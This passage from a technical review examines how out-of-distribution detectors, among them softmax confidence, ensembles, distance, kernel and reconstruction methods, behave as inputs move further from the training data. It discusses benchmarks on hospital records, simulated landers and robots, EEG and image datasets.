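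The maximum-logit detector does even worse in this example. The largest logit rises from 2 at α = 1 to 5 at α = 7 and 38 at α = 40, so the input looks less anomalous as α grows. The same happens with the energy score. But if every logit fell as α grew, both anomaly scores would rise without limit, while softmax confidence would still tend to 1.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) tested image classifiers on random noise with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. Across four training datasets, the AUROC of softmax confidence was between 0.001 and 0.119 on this noise, compared with 0.788 to 0.974 on ordinary OOD images. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, did no better (0.026 to 0.110), because the gap between the logits still grows linearly as the input is scaled up.

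The failure can also vary between training runs. In a test with two classes of house numbers and noise multiplied by 100, the mean AUROC over ten runs was 0.505, with a standard deviation of 0.423. Below-chance results also occur on hospital data, as the next section describes.

### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

An ensemble combines several networks and can use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà examined whether this avoids the problem in *Know Your Limits* (2020). They let a single feature grow without limit and held the others fixed, as might happen when one measurement in a table is faulty.

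They proved that four measures of uncertainty then converge to fixed values:

- the highest softmax probability
- the variance of the networks' predictions for each class
- the entropy of the average prediction
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions

The proof covers ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which produces several predictions from one network by randomly switching off units. It assumes that, in the outer region each network reaches, every logit has a non-zero weight on every feature.

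Under this assumption, all the logits go to plus or minus infinity. Each network usually becomes certain of one class, so the ensemble's uncertainty depends only on how many networks choose each class. If all five networks in an ensemble choose the same class, the entropy and mutual information fall to zero, and the AUROC tends to 0. If three choose one class and two choose another, the average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and both measures approach 0.67 (using natural logarithms). The AUROC can then be high only if most ID inputs have uncertainty below 0.67.

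A network doesn't always become certain far from the training data. If its leading classes have equal weights on the growing feature, their probabilities converge to values that depend on the other features.

The assumption of non-zero weights can fail where a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing feature. In one synthetic example, Ulmer and Cinà found a zero weight at about 6.3% of the points they plotted. They also found that large areas of constant uncertainty were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the networks to differ. Disagreement between networks can therefore help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will disagree.

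### Distances, trees, kernels and reconstruction

Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances both grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data. If every training example lies within a distance R of the origin, an input at distance r from the origin is at least r − R from its nearest neighbour. An input t units from a class centre along a principal axis of the data has a Mahalanobis distance of t/s from that centre, where s is the standard deviation along that axis.

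This holds in the space where the detector measures distance, which is often a network's feature space. Once an input moving outwards reaches a ReLU network's final region, each feature either changes at a constant rate or stays fixed. If any feature keeps changing, the nearest-neighbour distance grows without limit, even while the network's softmax confidence tends to 1. The Mahalanobis distance also grows without limit if its covariance matrix is invertible. If every feature stays fixed, so do both distances.

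An isolation forest's score becomes constant much sooner, because every random split falls between the smallest and largest training values in the node being split. If the only feature has training values 1, 2, 4 and 8, every split lies between 1 and 8, so inputs of 8, 80 and 8,000 fall on the same side of every split and get the same score. With several features, the score stops responding to a feature once that feature's value passes its outermost split.

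The constant score can be low when only a few features shift. With 100 features and eight splits on an input's path, the chance that no split uses a particular feature is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. If only that feature shifts, most trees give the same result as before, however large the shift.

A Gaussian-kernel density estimate sums terms exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to a training example and γ sets the width of the kernel. Every term tends to zero as the input moves away from the training data, so a score defined as minus the density rises towards zero and flattens. The score cannot exceed zero, so in exact arithmetic the AUROC still tends to 1. A one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel behaves similarly, because its score is a constant minus a sum of these terms with non-negative weights.

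Rounding in computer arithmetic can stop a density score from separating ID and OOD inputs. In standard double precision, exp(−z) becomes exactly zero when z exceeds about 745. With 1,000 independent features of standard deviation 1, the squared distance between two ID inputs averages 2,000. With γ = 0.5, a typical term in the density is therefore about exp(−1,000), which the computer stores as zero. ID and OOD inputs then tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. Using the log density avoids these ties, and the score then grows roughly as γd².

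Hein and colleagues also proved that a classifier whose logits are weighted sums of Gaussian kernels gives nearly equal class probabilities far from the training data. With K classes, every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least (1/γ) ln[C/ln(1 + Kε)]. C measures how much the kernel weights differ between classes. For K = 10, γ = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 at a distance of 2.64 or more. Softmax confidence can therefore detect distant inputs if the logits level off at equal values.

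Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so multiplying an input by 10 or 10,000 does not change its score. If the OOD inputs are scaled-up ID inputs, a cosine score computed on those inputs has an AUROC of 0.5 at every magnitude. If the shift instead adds a larger and larger amount in one fixed direction, the score approaches that direction's score, which may be close to a training example's score.

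The error of a reconstruction model can also depend on the direction in which an input lies from the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders, a common type of reconstruction model, can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from normal data. For example, suppose two features have mean zero and nearly always rise and fall together by about the same amount. A linear autoencoder that compresses each input to one number learns the diagonal line. It reconstructs (100, 100) with no error, so this extreme input scores lower than ID inputs that lie slightly off the line. The error for (100, −100), which is equally far from the mean, is about 141.

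### Bounded inputs

Hein and colleagues' theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, and an image may reach the edge of that range before the network becomes highly confident. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to ordinary images, though Hein and colleagues note that their technique can in principle find high-confidence inputs within the range. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that noise multiplied by 2,000 is no longer an image. Measurements in tables often have no strict limit.

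With realistic high-dimensional inputs, confidence often falls as the shift grows. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight image and text datasets with shifts such as noise and changes of style. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions usually moved towards the best constant prediction, which is the output that minimises training loss when the same output is given for every input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data.

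One proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the weights of later layers less well. The features would then shrink and the constants in the network would dominate its output, bringing it close to the best constant prediction. Exceptions include adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to mislead the network.

If features shrink far from the training data, the effect on softmax confidence depends on class balance. With ten equally common classes, confidence tends to 0.1, the lowest possible value, so the detector works well. If one of two classes makes up 95% of the training data, confidence tends to 0.95, and many ID inputs may look more anomalous than the OOD inputs. Shrinking features also limit feature-space distances, because the distance to a class centre tends to that centre's distance from zero as the features approach zero.

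Kang and colleagues measured shift by how well a small model could distinguish the training data from the test data. This scale reaches its maximum of 1 when the model separates them perfectly, so it can't show what happens as inputs move further away. Their results and those of Kristiadi and colleagues can both be right, because adding noise to an image may shrink its features, while multiplying its pixel values by 2,000 can increase the differences between the logits.

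### Current architectures

Many current networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their theorem extends to GELU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to fit x² between −3 and 3. In 14 of them, the output grew without limit on both sides of that range.

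Each GELU unit grows in only one direction, but most trained networks contain units that grow in opposite directions. A network with 64 units output about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000, so its growth was roughly linear. If a classifier's logits also grew linearly, at different rates, its softmax confidence would tend to 1, as in a ReLU network. However, these were regression networks with one input and no normalisation, and Rocha and colleagues claim unbounded growth only for networks without normalisation.

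Normalisation can remove the magnitude of the input. Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, rescales a layer's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each input. It turns both (10, 20, 30) and (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the layers that follow receive the same values in both cases. If every path through a classifier passes through such a layer, its logits stay bounded and softmax confidence can't reach 1, though it may still level off above its usual value on ID inputs. Batch normalisation doesn't remove the magnitude, because after training it applies a fixed affine function, which leaves a ReLU network piecewise affine.

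In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed infinitely wide, fully connected regression networks. They proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random initialisations, bounded however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training datasets lead to unbounded outputs. The guarantee depends on how training selects the weights, so it doesn't cover every set of weights that minimises the training loss.

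They also trained small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance in the target, compared with 31% for networks without it. Both had similar accuracy on the smaller proteins. Layer normalisation improved these predictions, but bounded outputs don't by themselves make an out-of-distribution input easier to detect.

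Removing normalisation can also change confidence on familiar inputs. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 in a version without layer normalisation, so the model was more confident. The paper links this to units that depend on layer normalisation to regulate confidence. None of these three studies measured the AUROC of a modern transformer classifier at increasing distances, so they don't establish how often the failure occurs in current systems.

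### Noise training and Bayesian last layers

Hein and colleagues proposed training the classifier to be uncertain on noise. Half of each training batch is noise images, and the loss penalises the highest class probability on them. In the stronger version, training first alters each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the classifier as confident as possible. They report lower confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, with similar accuracy on the original task. But the network is still piecewise affine, so the theorem applies outside the pixel range.

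Kristiadi and colleagues made the last layer Bayesian, giving each of its weights a distribution over plausible values rather than a single value. With a single feature φ, and a weight with mean μ and variance s, the confidence of a two-class network is approximately the logistic function of |μφ|/√(1 + πsφ²/8). For large φ, the numerator and denominator both grow roughly linearly, so confidence levels off below 1. With μ = 2, the limit is 0.96 when s = 1 and 0.65 when s = 25. Whether this makes distant inputs detectable depends on how confident the network is on in-distribution inputs.

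The theorem covers two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the approach with more classes. One version used a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights of the last layer. Another replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty over whole functions, and retrained the network. The table gives AUROCs on noise multiplied by 2,000.

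| Training data | Ordinary softmax | Last-layer Laplace | Last-layer Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.119 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.903 |

The Laplace approximation failed on MNIST because it was more confident on the noise (99.9% on average) than on the ID test images (98.4%). A version that covered every layer and modelled correlations between weights reached 0.973. The Laplace results may be somewhat too favorable, since Kristiadi and colleagues used unscaled random noise to choose how uncertain the weights should be. Ulmer and Cinà also suggest making networks "distance-aware", but they don't test this.

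### Which detectors must converge

The next table shows which detectors the ceiling effect must eventually cover when inputs keep moving in one direction.

| Detector | Score at very large distances | Must AUROC approach 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance on inputs | Grows without limit | Yes |
| The same distances on network features | Grows if the features keep moving away | Only in that case |
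| Gaussian-kernel density, using logarithms | Grows without limit | Yes |
| Isolation forest | Constant beyond the last split | No |
| Softmax confidence, ReLU network | Usually falls to its minimum | No, it may approach 0 |
| Ensemble uncertainty, ReLU networks | Usually constant | No |
| Softmax confidence after layer normalisation | Bounded, may be high or low | No |
| Cosine similarity on inputs | Depends on direction | No |
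| Reconstruction error | May be zero in some directions | No |

The gap between two detectors can grow with distance from the training data if only one has an AUROC that approaches 1. A large gap can open even when neither AUROC is certain to approach 1. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, Kristiadi and colleagues found that ordinary softmax confidence detected house numbers better than the version with a Gaussian process, by 0.788 to 0.631. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the version with a Gaussian process was better, by 0.903 to 0.028.

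## Experiments that vary the shift directly

A researcher can create OOD data by altering ID data by a chosen amount. Testing each detector at several magnitudes, with the same ID data and type of change, gives a performance curve for each detector. Comparing the curves shows whether the gaps between detectors shrink as the shift grows.

### One altered feature in hospital records

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, varied the size of the shift in intensive-care records. They trained models to predict in-hospital death from a patient's first 48 hours of data. They then picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and measured how well each model's uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals. They repeated this with 100 features for each factor and averaged the AUROCs.

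For most models, the detection AUROC fell as the factor grew and ended far below chance, because the networks became more confident at extreme values. The exceptions were an autoencoder, a probabilistic form of principal component analysis (PPCA), an anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a distribution over a network's weights. However, Bayes-by-Backprop predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.62, compared with about 0.85 for an ordinary network.

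*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated the test with more detectors on eICU and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of intensive-care patients. Seven detectors model the ID data directly. The other 17 use a trained classifier, and each was run with three types of classifier: a plain network (MLP), a ResNet with batch normalisation, and a transformer. The table gives AUROCs on eICU for a selection of detectors, averaged over 100 features and five training runs.

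| Detector | Classifier | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | None | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| PPCA | None | 0.807 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Autoencoder | None | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Normalising flow | None | 0.702 | 0.821 | 0.877 |
| DUE | None | 0.639 | 0.805 | 0.887 |
| HI-VAE | None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Mahalanobis | ResNet | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
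| Mahalanobis | Transformer | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.875 |
| Nearest neighbour | MLP | 0.603 | 0.680 | 0.709 |
| Softmax confidence | MLP | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Softmax confidence | ResNet | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| Softmax confidence | Transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours. A normalising flow transforms the ID data into a normal distribution. DUE combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, and HI-VAE is an autoencoder for mixed data types.

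Among the detectors that work well, the gaps in AUROC shrink as the shift grows. The local outlier factor leads DUE by 0.205 at a factor of 10, by 0.089 at 100 and by 0.018 at 1,000. On MIMIC-IV, its lead falls from 0.181 to 0.039. The detectors still differ widely in the shift size at which they reach a given AUROC. The autoencoder reaches 0.884 at a factor of 100, while DUE reaches a similar value, 0.887, only at a factor of 1,000.

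Other gaps grow, such as the local outlier factor's lead over softmax confidence on the ResNet, which rises from 0.350 at a factor of 10 to 0.737 at 1,000. With the transformer, softmax confidence becomes a better detector as the factor grows. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit the transformer's attention mechanism, but layer normalisation could also be responsible. In a two-dimensional example, their transformer still became more confident in some directions away from the training data.

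The ranking of detectors can also change as the factor grows. On the MLP, the nearest-neighbour detector leads OpenMax, which fits a Weibull distribution to the logits, by 0.077 at a factor of 10 but trails it by 0.065 at a factor of 1,000. This reversal doesn't occur on MIMIC-IV, where the nearest-neighbour detector stays slightly ahead. With the ResNet on eICU, the Mahalanobis detector also overtakes the local outlier factor, but only by 0.008, which is less than the variation between runs.

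The best detectors level off near 0.9, even though the previous section's argument implies that distances on the inputs should eventually give an AUROC of 1. One likely reason is that multiplication doesn't change a value of zero, so patients with a zero for the chosen feature have altered records identical to the originals. If 20% of patients have a zero, a detector that ranks every changed record above all ID records, but scores the unchanged ones like ID records, would have an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Differences between detectors would then shrink as they approached this maximum.

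The same problem complicates the results at smaller factors, since multiplying a value at or near zero by 10 makes little difference. Azizmalayeri and colleagues treat the weak performance at a factor of 10 as evidence that detectors could improve, but their reasoning assumes that scaling ensures the altered data clearly differ from the ID data.

### Near and far patients

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested detectors on data from real patients. For far-OOD data, they used one database as ID and another as OOD. For near-OOD data, they split a single database by a patient characteristic. In the age split, for example, patients over 70 are ID and the others are OOD. In the care-unit split, patients first admitted to a cardiovascular intensive-care unit are ID. Each column below is labeled with its ID database.

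| Detector | eICU, far | eICU, ethnicity | eICU, age | MIMIC-IV, far | MIMIC-IV, care unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 0.794 |
| Normalising flow | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.874 | 0.318 |
| DUE | 0.734 | 0.537 | 0.495 | 0.982 | 0.598 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.584 | 0.516 | 0.997 | 0.740 |
| Softmax confidence, MLP | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.134 | 0.660 |
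| Softmax confidence, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.195 | 0.650 |
| Softmax confidence, transformer | 0.743 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.661 | 0.776 |

They conclude that the problem "appears to be solved for far-OODs". This is reasonable if it means that some detectors, such as the autoencoder, separate the two databases well, but it is wrong about detectors in general. Only seven of the 58 detectors they tested (counting each pairing of a detector with a classifier separately) reached an AUROC of 0.90 on far-OOD data in both databases. With MIMIC-IV as the ID data, 18 of the 58 performed below chance, all of them on the MLP or the ResNet.

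Reversing the sign of the score would correct one ranking but worsen another, as in the previous section's ReLU example. For softmax confidence on the MLP, it would raise the far-OOD AUROC on MIMIC-IV from 0.134 to 0.866 but lower the care-unit AUROC from 0.660 to 0.340.

The far-OOD result also comes from a single pair of databases, which may be unusually easy to tell apart. Ulmer and colleagues plotted eICU and MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, in the same feature space and found almost no overlap. A detector might separate the databases by differences in how hospitals treat patients or record data, and still miss an unusual patient within one hospital.

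In eICU, detector performance varies more on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data. All 58 AUROCs on the age split lie between 0.444 and 0.517, while those on far-OOD data range from 0.393 to 1.000. The small differences on the age split may reflect overlap between the two age groups, since patients aged 69 and 71 can have very similar records.

### Altered dynamics in a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to act by trial and error. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft in an environment called LunarLander. The researchers introduced a fault a third of the way through each run.

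One fault, dynamics scaling, multiplies every change in the spacecraft's state by 1 + 1.5 × severity. At a severity of 0.1, each movement is therefore 15% larger than normal. The detector, PEDM, uses an ensemble of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. It draws several predictions from each network, and its score is the smallest squared error among them. These are the results over 20 runs per severity:

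| Severity | Size of each movement, relative to normal | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

Detection becomes easier at each step in severity, but the gains shrink. AUROC rises by 0.106 when severity goes from 0.1 to 0.2, but by only 0.045 when it goes from 0.6 to 0.8. The equal-variance Gaussian model from the statistical section doesn't describe these scores well. Under that model, AUROCs of 0.608 and 0.927 would correspond to FPR@95 values of about 90% and 34%, both much higher than the measured values. The two metrics therefore have to be measured separately.

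A sweep of one detector can't show whether the gaps between detectors narrow as the shift grows. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors in their main experiment. For dynamics scaling, they report an AUROC of 0.927 for PEDM, which matches the sweep at a severity of 0.8, and 0.899 for a detector based on time-series features. Because the sweep covers only PEDM, it is compatible with either a shrinking or a growing gap between the two. If the time-series detector scored 0.55 at a severity of 0.1, the gap would shrink from about 0.06 there to 0.03 at 0.8, whereas if it scored 0.60, the gap would grow from about 0.01 to 0.03.

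In the main experiment, the best detector depends on the type of fault. The time-series detector has the highest AUROC for sensor noise, a kernel density estimate for a sudden change in the distribution of states, and PEDM for altered dynamics. If the scaling applies only when the main engine fires, the best AUROC is just 0.636. Despite its high AUROC, PEDM raises alarms late under its own threshold.

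Some scores change during a normal landing, so a detector can appear to respond to a fault when its score is only changing with time. To control for this, Mittag and colleagues compare each score after the fault with a score from a fault-free run at the same time step. When they labelled the later part of fault-free runs as anomalous, a detector that measures how quickly nearby trajectories diverge had an AUROC of 0.812. Its average AUROC across the nine faults was 0.901 without the time-matched comparison and 0.539 with it.

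### Gradual drift in simulated robots

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) varied the speed of a drift instead of the size of a sudden fault. Hong trained a world model for each of four simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). A world model is a network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The detectors flag unusual prediction errors.

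Each run starts with 300 normal steps. In the linear condition, Hong then adds an error to the robot's velocity readings. The error grows by ε at every step and reaches about 700ε by step 1,000. Hong tests 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of settings, and measures performance by the detection rate, the share of runs in which the detector raises an alarm.

Hong reports that the detection rate follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve as drift speed increases. It stays near 0% for slow drifts, rises steeply over a narrow range of speeds, and stays near 100% for fast drifts. The threshold drift speed, where the rise occurs, depends on the detector's settings. One family of detectors raises an alarm after W consecutive steps in which the smoothed prediction error is at least z standard deviations above normal. For HalfCheetah, the threshold ranges from about 0.0003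 with low z and W to about 0.004 with high values.

The curves have the same shape but different positions, so the gap between them is horizontal. The strict setting needs a drift about 13 times as fast to reach the same detection rate. As in the Gaussian model, the vertical gap is largest at intermediate shifts. At ε = 0.001, the lenient setting catches most drifts and the strict setting catches few. Well below 0.0003 both miss nearly all drifts, and well above 0.004 both catch nearly all of them.

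However, a lower threshold doesn't necessarily mean a better detector, because raising more alarms of every kind, including false ones, can also lower the threshold. Hong fitted a formula in which the HalfCheetah threshold is proportional to z^0.43 × W^0.23. Across the settings included in the fit (z from 2 to 4 and W from 3 to 20), the predicted threshold varies by at most a factor of 2.1. The rest of the 13-fold range therefore probably comes from the settings with W = 1, which Hong excluded from the fit and describes as having a high false-alarm rate.

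For Walker2d, most of the apparent horizontal gap was a difference in false alarms. Its detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs even at the lowest drift speed. Hong corrected for this with (detection rate − false-alarm rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate), which turns a 60% detection rate with a 44% false-alarm rate into 29%. After the correction, every setting had a threshold close to 0.002. However, Hong measured false alarms at ε = 0.0001 rather than with no drift. For Ant, the reported thresholds start at 0.0001, so some of the alarms counted as false there could be real detections.

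The threshold for one robot doesn't apply to another. Hopper's world model had the smallest normal prediction error of the four, yet Hopper had the highest thresholds, at 0.007 to 0.012. Making the world models larger reduced their prediction errors but barely changed the curves, because these detectors measure an error relative to its normal spread.

Hopper is also an exception to the S-shaped pattern. At moderate drift speeds, the robot falls before a detector has enough data to raise an alarm. At ε = 0.05, it falls after 25 steps on average, and no detector raises an alarm. Detection succeeds at lower speeds just above the threshold and at much higher speeds. A larger shift can therefore be harder to detect when it leaves the detector with less data.

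No detector responded to sinusoidal drift, in which the added error swings between −ε and +ε every 100 steps. Hong concludes that periodic drift is undetectable from prediction errors because positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The score squares the prediction error at every step, so errors of opposite sign don't cancel. Sinusoidal drift is also much smaller than linear drift at the same ε, since the linear error grows to about 700ε while the sinusoidal error never exceeds ε. The largest sinusoidal error tested was 0.5, which a linear drift with ε = 0.0007 also reaches by the end of a run. For Hopper, that is a tenth of the lowest detection threshold. The detectors may have missed the sinusoidal drift partly because it was small.

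### Other signals, text and language-model activations

The closest parallel to the hospital benchmark is *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which tests several detectors on brain-wave recordings altered at increasing severity. Detectors based on a classifier, including softmax confidence and the energy score, mostly stayed near chance. Detectors based on generative models, which learn the distribution of the recordings, improved as severity increased, so the gap between the two families grew. The energy score improved with severity under high-pass filtering but worsened under resampling, so even for a single detector, whether a larger shift helped depended on the direction of the shift.

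Gaps did shrink as anomalies grew larger in a simulation in *Detection of collective and point anomalies* (2025), which compares a method for finding anomalies in time series with versions that know the true trend, the true seasonal pattern or both. For short anomalies, average accuracy across the four versions ranged from 0.734 to 0.754 at magnitudes between 1 and 3, and from 0.904 to 0.905 at magnitudes between 2 and 5. Small gaps are unsurprising between variants of one method. But when weak anomalies were very long, accuracy was 0.646 for the ordinary method and 0.871 for the version that knew both patterns, so an anomaly's length can affect the gap more than its magnitude does.

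Some studies vary the size of the shift but pool the results across sizes, which hides its effect. *Smart Sensing for Safer Bridges* (2026) adds artificial anomalies of three strengths to the signals from three bridge sensors. Of the 18 anomalies in each signal, an isolation forest found 0, 18 and 13, and a signal-processing method found 0, 6 and 1. Both therefore missed all six "extreme" anomalies in one signal. The isolation forest found more anomalies in the other two, but the pooled totals don't show whether its lead was larger for weak anomalies. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also pools all severity levels of each corruption in CIFAR-10C.

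Testing at a single shift size can be just as uninformative. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), two statistical tests for a change in a dataset both detected a shift of 0.3 in all 50 trials, the maximum possible, so the result doesn't show which is better. Even a test with a true detection rate of 95% would detect the shift in all 50 trials about 8% of the time.

For text, *SOL* (2026) uses the internal representations of several language models to measure the distance between a set of clean documents and a set with some of the words shuffled. With 1% of words shuffled, the distance was 46% larger than between two clean sets for GPT-2 Large, but only 2% to 6% larger for three text embedding models. More corruption didn't always increase the distance, which in one case fell from 2,322 to 2,060 as the share of corrupted text rose from 20% to 50%. Distances between sets of documents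 don't give an AUROC for single inputs, but a detector that uses the same representations could be affected in the same way.

Researchers can also shift a language model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. They inject a vector that represents a concept, multiplied by a chosen strength, and test whether the model reports the injection. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), a version of Gemma 2 9B trained for this task detected almost no injections at strengths below 1 but more than 90% at a strength of 2. This resembles the steep rise in Hong's experiment. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds that a Qwen model starts to detect injections at lower strengths than a Llama model, which is another horizontal gap. But the vectors come from each model's own activations and may differ in length, so the same strength may produce shifts of different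 sizes. Stronger injections also made both models less coherent, which limits the range of strengths that can be tested.

Studies that compare several detectors on ordinary text more often vary the dataset than the size of the shift. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests five detectors on the language model Pythia-160M with five OOD datasets. The best and worst detectors differ in AUROC by 0.53 on 4chan posts, 0.20 on a collection of reports and 0.18 on Twitter posts. The differences on the reports and the Twitter posts are similar, even though the detectors do poorly on average on the reports and well on the Twitter posts. Because the datasets have no common scale of shift size, these results can't show how a larger shift would change the differences between detectors.

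### Chosen directions and real shifts

A sweep can show how detector performance changes as a shift grows in one chosen direction. Every step alters the same ID data, so a change in performance can't be due to switching to an OOD dataset with different content. Other things may still change along with the shift. In the lander and robot experiments, the fault changes the agent's later actions, so a larger fault also leads the agent into different situations. Detectors may be responding to those situations as well as to the fault.

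Averaging over directions can hide differences between them. The local outlier factor's average AUROC of 0.844 at a factor of 10 could mean that every feature gives about 0.844, or that 69% of the features give perfect detection and the other 31% give chance performance. If an operator's most failure-prone sensor were in the second group, the detector would do no better than chance at catching its failures.

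Real shifts may not follow any of the chosen directions. In the hospital benchmark, each measurement that varies over time contributes 42 features: six statistics over each of seven time windows. The test multiplies only one of these features. Multiplying a patient's mean heart rate by 10 can leave it above the maximum, which is impossible for real readings. A sensor that multiplied every reading by 10 would also raise the minimum and maximum, so the features would remain consistent with each other. A detector that relies on relationships between features might therefore flag the artificial record more easily than a real sensor fault of the same size.

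Changes in the patient population usually spread across many features. When Ulmer and colleagues held out groups of patients by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission, every model failed to detect them reliably, including the autoencoder and PPCA, which had done well in the scaling test. Newborns were the only exception, and they also differed from the training patients on the largest share of features. On eICU in the later benchmark, the autoencoder has an AUROC of 0.900 when one feature is multiplied by 1,000, but 0.500 on the age split. Extending the scaling curve to smaller factors wouldn't predict the age-split result, because younger and older patients differ in more than one feature.

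The scale also affects how useful a sweep is. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) shifts the age feature in a census dataset by 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, which a hospital or bank could compare with changes in its own population. A factor of 1,000 or a severity of 0.8 has no such meaning. A sweep over these values can show that one detector needs a larger shift than another, but relating that difference to real data requires measuring how far, and in which direction, real data move.

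## Image benchmarks graded by distance

Natural photographs of unfamiliar objects have no severity setting, so to grade them by shift size, researchers collect the images first and then measure how far each image or dataset lies from the training data. They often measure this distance in the feature space of CLIP, the model of images and text mentioned earlier, because distances between raw pixels reflect content poorly.

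Many benchmarks treat every image with a new label as OOD. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a new label doesn't always mean new content. "African bush elephant" and "African elephant" count as different classes, "corn" overlaps with "food", and a picture labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is one of the classifier's own classes. They compare deciding what counts as OOD to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), grades images by distance without fixing the point where OOD begins.

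### Separating content from style

IS-OOD uses ImageNet-1K as its ID data and takes its 11.6 million test images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. CLIP represents each image or text as a vector in a shared space. Long and colleagues multiply this vector by a square matrix, then treat the first half of the result as the semantic part (content) and the second half as the covariate part (appearance).

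They learn the matrix from text because text is easy to edit. For example, they might start with "a photo of a wolf", then change the content to get "a photo of a gasket" and the style to get "a sketch of a wolf". Training pulls the sketch of the wolf closer to the original than the photo of the gasket in the semantic half, and does the opposite in the covariate half. A penalty keeps the matrix close to orthogonal, so it rotates the space and loses very little information. Because CLIP places images near texts that describe them, the same matrix should also separate content from style in images.

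For each test image, Long and colleagues then compute the cosine distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image, separately in each half. They don't use the nearest image because it can be close by chance. Eight semantic levels and eight covariate levels give 64 subsets.

To check the split, they classified images by matching the full vector and each half to the class names. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy was 70.1% with the full vector, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. The covariate half's accuracy, which they describe as extremely low, is still above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so that half carries some information about content.

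The 64 subsets differ greatly in size. Of the images at semantic level 1, 91% are at covariate level 1 or 2, compared with less than 2% of those at semantic level 8. Only nine images combine semantic level 1 with covariate level 7. Natural images of unfamiliar objects also tend to look unfamiliar in other ways, so parts of the grid are almost empty. Long and colleagues omit subsets with too few images.

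### How detectors respond to new content

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier. Besides the familiar ones, these include:

- ODIN, which adds temperature scaling and a small change to the input to softmax confidence
- ASH, which removes most of the network's activations before computing the logits
- DICE, which computes the logits from only the most important weights in the last layer
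- RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features
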